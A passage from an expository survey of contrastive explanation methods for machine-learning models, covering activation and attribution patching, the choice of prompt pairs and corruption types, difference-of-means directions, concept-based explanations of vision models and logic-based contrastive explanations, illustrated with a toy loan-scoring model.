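log *p*(*A*) − log *p*(*B*) = Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | prompt, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁) − Σ log *p*(*b*ₜ | prompt, *b*₁ … *b*ₜ₋₁)

Several recent methods give pointwise explanations of longer outputs, without naming a foil. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a sum of log-probabilities for a phrase, and *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages AttnLRP scores over all the tokens the model writes. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a complete response, including its reasoning, by dividing up the change in its log-probability when chosen parts of the prompt are masked.

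An output and its foil can differ in length, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Each additional token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, so a longer output tends to score lower whatever its content. The tokens of a short word may also begin a longer one, as with "car" and "carpet". In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) deal with this by calculating the probability of complete words. They studied speech translation, where the English word "curious" can become "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian, depending on the speaker's gender.

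For translations into French, subtracting the two words' changes in probability gave maps that correlated at 0.93 with pointwise maps. The chosen word was often so much likelier than the foil that the foil had almost no influence. Dividing by the two words' combined probability, as Jacovi and colleagues do, lowered the correlation to 0.33. Conti and colleagues then hid the 5% of sound features that scored highest on these maps. In the cases where the model still produced either form, it switched over 70% of the feminine words to masculine. Few masculine words switched to feminine, perhaps because masculine is the model's default.

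Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, compared whole sentences in a small model that fills in text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Each question asked whether something was an A or a B, so swapping the two options always produced a foil. But the model gave the other option in only 69 of its 214 failures. Those 69 (32%) were usable, and Aswal and Hudelot excluded the other 145 as too far from the expected kind of answer.

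The wrong answers drew their support mostly from the facts that the model cited, although the researchers had expected it to come from irrelevant facts in the prompt. Where the cited facts differed from those on the correct path, both received about the same support. The contrast was available for all these failures, but it did not show that misplaced weight caused them.

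## Explaining the difference between two inputs or two groups of inputs

A language model that reads "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" should continue with "Mary". If Mary gives the milk instead, it should continue with "John". The question here is why the model treats two inputs differently, whereas a foil is another possible output for the same input. Shapley values computed against a single reference can divide the difference in output among the input's features. Activation patching traces the difference to parts inside the model.

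### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the usual procedure step by step. The procedure needs a *clean* prompt that produces the behaviour of interest and a *corrupted* prompt that doesn't.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one internal state with the saved clean one and let the later layers recompute.
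4. Measure how much of the difference between the two outputs has returned.

The overwritten state is often the output of an *attention head*, one of several units in each layer that move information between tokens. Researchers repeat the last two steps for every component they want to test.

With the logit difference (LD) between the two answers as the measure, the score is

patching score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

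Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference there to 1.5, the score is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, meaning this head restores 75% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because some components lower the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong one's.

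In the loan model, the internal states are the debt term and the product of income and savings. The product is 6 and the debt term is −2 for the refused applicant, (3, 2, 1), while they are 8 and 0 for the approved one, (2, 4, 0). Copying the approved applicant's product into the refused applicant's run raises the score from 4 to 6, which closes half of the 4-point gap. Copying the debt term has the same effect. Copying the final score closes the whole gap but explains nothing, because a late state already contains the results of all earlier steps.

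A patch can also get a high score by damaging the model's computation. In the name example, a patch that left the model with no preference between "Mary" and "John" would score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers' logits separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control and testing on new prompts.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give different results, just as removing income from the loan application gave a different attribution from adding it to an empty one. If the behaviour needs two components together, removing either one destroys it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one changes nothing. Backup heads in language models provide this kind of redundancy by partly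 taking over when a patch disables another head.

### Attribution patching

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of patched runs equals the number of inputs times the number of components. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so testing each on 500 prompt pairs takes 72,000 patched runs.

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all these effects from one backward pass per pair. If *M* is the output measure, *a* a component's state in the run that receives the patch and *a*′ its state in the other run, then

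estimated effect = ∇*M*(*a*) · (*a*′ − *a*)

This multiplies the gradient by the change in an internal state instead of by the input, and it has the same weakness as gradient × input. If the lender caps scores at 6, replacing the refused applicant's savings of 2 with the approved applicant's 4 raises the score from 4 to 6. The slope for savings is 3, so the estimated rise is 3 × 2 = 6 points instead of 2. In the other direction, the estimate is 0 because the slope is 0 at the cap. Replacing the approved applicant's savings with 2 would actually lower the score from 6 to 4.

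*AtP* (2024) describes similar misses in language models, which occur when attention weights have levelled off or when large positive and negative effects cancel out.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of all true effects. One GPT-2 head that helps to detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect.

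The largest errors came from the later layers' response to a patch, rather than from the patched component itself. Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding a term for the output's curvature, and can also split the patch into several small steps. In the capped loan example, five steps from savings of 2 to savings of 4 give an estimate of 2.4 points, close to the true value of 2.

In the experiments, the five-step version reduced the error on name-swap tasks from 15–22% to 3–18%, but on factual questions only from 42–69% to 32–64%. This may be partly because the factual prompts contained a random token in place of a real one, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For factual recall, it therefore seems wise to use attribution patching only to choose candidates for exact tests.

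### What makes a good pair

Patching can only locate components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this limitation with variations on the sentence about John and Mary.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position, because the answer is still the second name |
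| John and Mary … Alice | Whether the model registers that a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All components relevant to the task |

In the first two rows, both prompts call for a name, so components that only make the model produce some name don't show up.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same principle to multiple-choice questions by changing either the letter of the correct answer or its content. A patching result for one change wouldn't apply to the other.

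The prompts also need to match in length and format. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs its data to meet this requirement. Patching copies a state from one token position to the same position in the other run. If one name is two tokens long and the other is one, all the later positions no longer line up. Gemma's tokenizer splits a number such as 42 into two tokens, which kept Zhang and Wang from running several methods on a task with two-digit numbers.

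One way around this is to give the model the same response after both prompts and match positions within the response. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), patching two selected sets of tokens in this way recovered 16% of the difference between the output distributions in one model and 19% in another. Most of the difference must therefore have reached the output without passing through those tokens.

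Both prompts should also be natural, so that the model processes them in its usual way. The outputs must clearly differ, because the gap between them is the denominator of the patching score. If the gap is only 0.1, a random shift of 0.05 looks like a 50% recovery.

### How the type of corruption changes the conclusions

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used patching to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle feed-forward layers. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors representing the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the subject by a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". The peak in those layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects, where it barely stood out.

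The two methods also identified different attention heads in the name task. Under noise, a head that normally helps detect repeated names appeared to harm performance on two of three measures. The noise apparently disrupted the model instead of only removing information. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave the correct name 58% of their attention, but under noise they split it almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full logit gap after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise was added.

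Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens where possible, but the results can depend on which tokens are swapped. When they changed only the second mention of the giver, they missed most of the three attention heads that copy the answer, but almost every method found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

Newer work examines *circuits*, subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small and found that the circuit changed with it. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, they also compared replacing a state with its value on a corrupted prompt and replacing it with its average over the dataset. With the other settings unchanged, the two resulting circuits for comparing years shared 57% of the connections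 found in either one. The two circuits for subject–verb agreement shared 96%, but this is less reassuring because both disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the inputs.

Different circuits don't necessarily implement different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers varied the words but not the type of corruption, so their result doesn't show whether noise and token swaps reveal the same mechanism. It does suggest testing two circuits on each other's prompts before concluding that they use different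 mechanisms.

### Directions from many pairs

One pair may also be unrepresentative. When Méloux and colleagues calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs by about half its average size. Averaging over 25 independent pairs would reduce the uncertainty from this variation to about 10% of the average effect.

The same kind of averaging can describe how a model represents a property, such as politeness. Researchers collect *n* pairs of prompts in which *x*⁺ has the property and *x*⁻ lacks it, record the vector of internal values *h* at one layer, and calculate

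*d* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)]

The vector *d* is the mean of one group's internal values minus the mean of the other's, so it is called a *difference-of-means direction*. Projecting a new input's internal values onto *d* gives an estimate of how strongly the input has the property that distinguishes the groups. Adding *d* to those values may make the model behave as if the property were stronger.

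Many pairs help because incidental differences point in different directions. Suppose a lender wants a direction for thrift and compares four thrifty applicants with four others. The differences in income, savings and debt are (2, 3, −1), (−2, 3, −1), (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). They average (0, 2, −1), so the differences in income have cancelled out. In general, each pair's difference consists of three parts:

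*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻) = intended property + shared side effect + incidental differenceᵢ

If the incidental differences are independent and average zero, the typical size of their mean over *n* pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the side effect shared by every pair doesn't shrink. If the thrifty applicant earns one unit more in every pair, the direction includes that unit of income however many pairs the lender collects. Likewise, if every polite prompt is longer than its rude counterpart, the direction partly represents length.

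*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found a similar problem in averages of attribution-patching estimates. The estimate for each component tended to be wrong in the same direction on every prompt, so averaging did not remove the error. Taking exact measurements on some prompts and adding each component's average error to its estimate cut the error of these averages by 75–79% on factual questions. For a difference-of-means direction, the closest equivalent is a set of pairs in which the suspected side effect varies while the property stays the same.

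A direction also misses any difference that doesn't change the mean. A group with savings of 1 and 3 has the same average as one in which everyone has 2, so *d* is zero even though the groups are easy to tell apart. A property may also have no single direction that fits every input. In the loan model, one more unit of savings raises the internal product by the applicant's income. If one person's income is 1 and another's is 5, the average increase of 3 is wrong for both.

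### Concepts across sets of images

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use concept directions to explain a model's *behaviour*, which they define as a set of images with the same outcome, such as all the trucks the model misclassifies. They obtain the directions from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, by averaging its vectors for captions that mention a concept. A linear map connects CLIP's internal values to those of the model they are explaining.

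For each image, the software looks for two kinds of explanation:

- An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the software erases all the others.
- A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

The "contrastive" explanations here don't involve a second image or a named foil. The software counts how many images in the set share each explanation. With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to check, so the researchers limit the search. They also assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to another one, so each check takes only one run of the model's final part.

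For correctly classified ships, one abductive explanation consisted only of the concept "harbour". If the directions are accurate, the model can recognise some ships from their surroundings. In most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, and explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. This coverage was easier to achieve because the researchers included only images for which keeping all the concepts preserved the prediction, and because in several settings the search found hundreds of explanations per image.

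Mixing images from several behaviours lowered the share each explanation covered, which suggests the explanations are specific to a behaviour. A user could contrast two groups, such as trucks a model recognises and trucks it misses, by comparing how often each explanation occurs in each group.

Some results cast doubt on whether the directions isolate the concepts they are named after. For satellite images of annual crops, two of the five most widely shared explanations were "fairy" and "coal". For lakes that the model mistook for forests, the most widely shared explanations included a combination of "fog", "rat" and "duck". The "fairy" direction probably represents something else, perhaps a colour or texture. Canizales and colleagues instead treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that a model uses spurious evidence. They acknowledge that inaccurate linear maps may explain why VGG19, an older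 image network, had the least plausible explanations. One erasure method often changed this network's predictions even when it erased nothing, so they did not use that method for VGG19.

### Contrasts in formal logic

Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define a contrast between two inputs directly. Let *S* and *S*′ be descriptions of the inputs, φ the condition for the first outcome and ψ the condition for the second. An explanation consists of three formulas: θ for what is particular to the first input, θ′ for what is particular to the second, and χ for their shared background. With ⊨ meaning "guarantees", they must satisfy

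*S* ⊨ (θ and χ) ⊨ (φ and not ψ)

*S*′ ⊨ (θ′ and χ) ⊨ (ψ and not φ)

The total length of the three formulas must be as short as possible. If several solutions are equally short, the one with the longest shared background is chosen. Lipton's condition for contrastive explanations partly inspired this definition.

Suppose every loan applicant has an income of 2 or 3, savings of 2 or 4 and a debt of 0 or 1. To explain why the lender refused (3, 2, 1) but approved (3, 4, 1), the shortest solution is

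- θ: savings are 2
- θ′: savings are 4
- χ: debt is 1

Debt belongs in the background because it is the same for both applicants but necessary for the refusal. With savings of 2 and no debt, the first applicant would have passed. Income doesn't appear because the lender refuses applicants with savings of 2 and a debt of 1 at either income.

If the approved applicant is (2, 4, 0) instead, the two applicants have no value in common, so the explanation has no shared background. It becomes "savings are 2 and debt is 1" for the refused applicant and "savings are 4" for the approved one. Income is again missing, although its Shapley value for this pair is 3 points, because the logical explanation contains only enough to guarantee each decision, while Shapley values divide the whole difference between the scores. The guarantee also depends on which values are permitted. If incomes of 4 were possible,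 savings of 2 and a debt of 1 would no longer guarantee a refusal.

The same framework can compare two whole classes. The formulas must describe exactly the inputs in one class but not the other, so they cover every difference between the classes. A simpler version returns one *minimal separator*, the shortest condition that is true of every input in the first class and none in the second.

Geibinger and colleagues tested the class comparison on small decision trees for three datasets. For two species of iris, the shared background was a petal length above 2.45 cm. They also explained the classification of single flowers by comparing each one with a hypothetical alternative. The tree classified one flower as versicolor because its petals were between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide. According to the paper's formulas, the tree would have classified it as virginica if its petals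 had been wider, although the accompanying text refers to longer petals.

All of these definitions are hard to use on large models because they require so much computation. An explanation has to hold for every possible input that fits it, and even checking one proposed explanation can be hard. Geibinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both the two-input and the class comparison. Most computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. Geibinger and colleagues did not implement the comparison of two given inputs, and their largest tree was only four levels deep.
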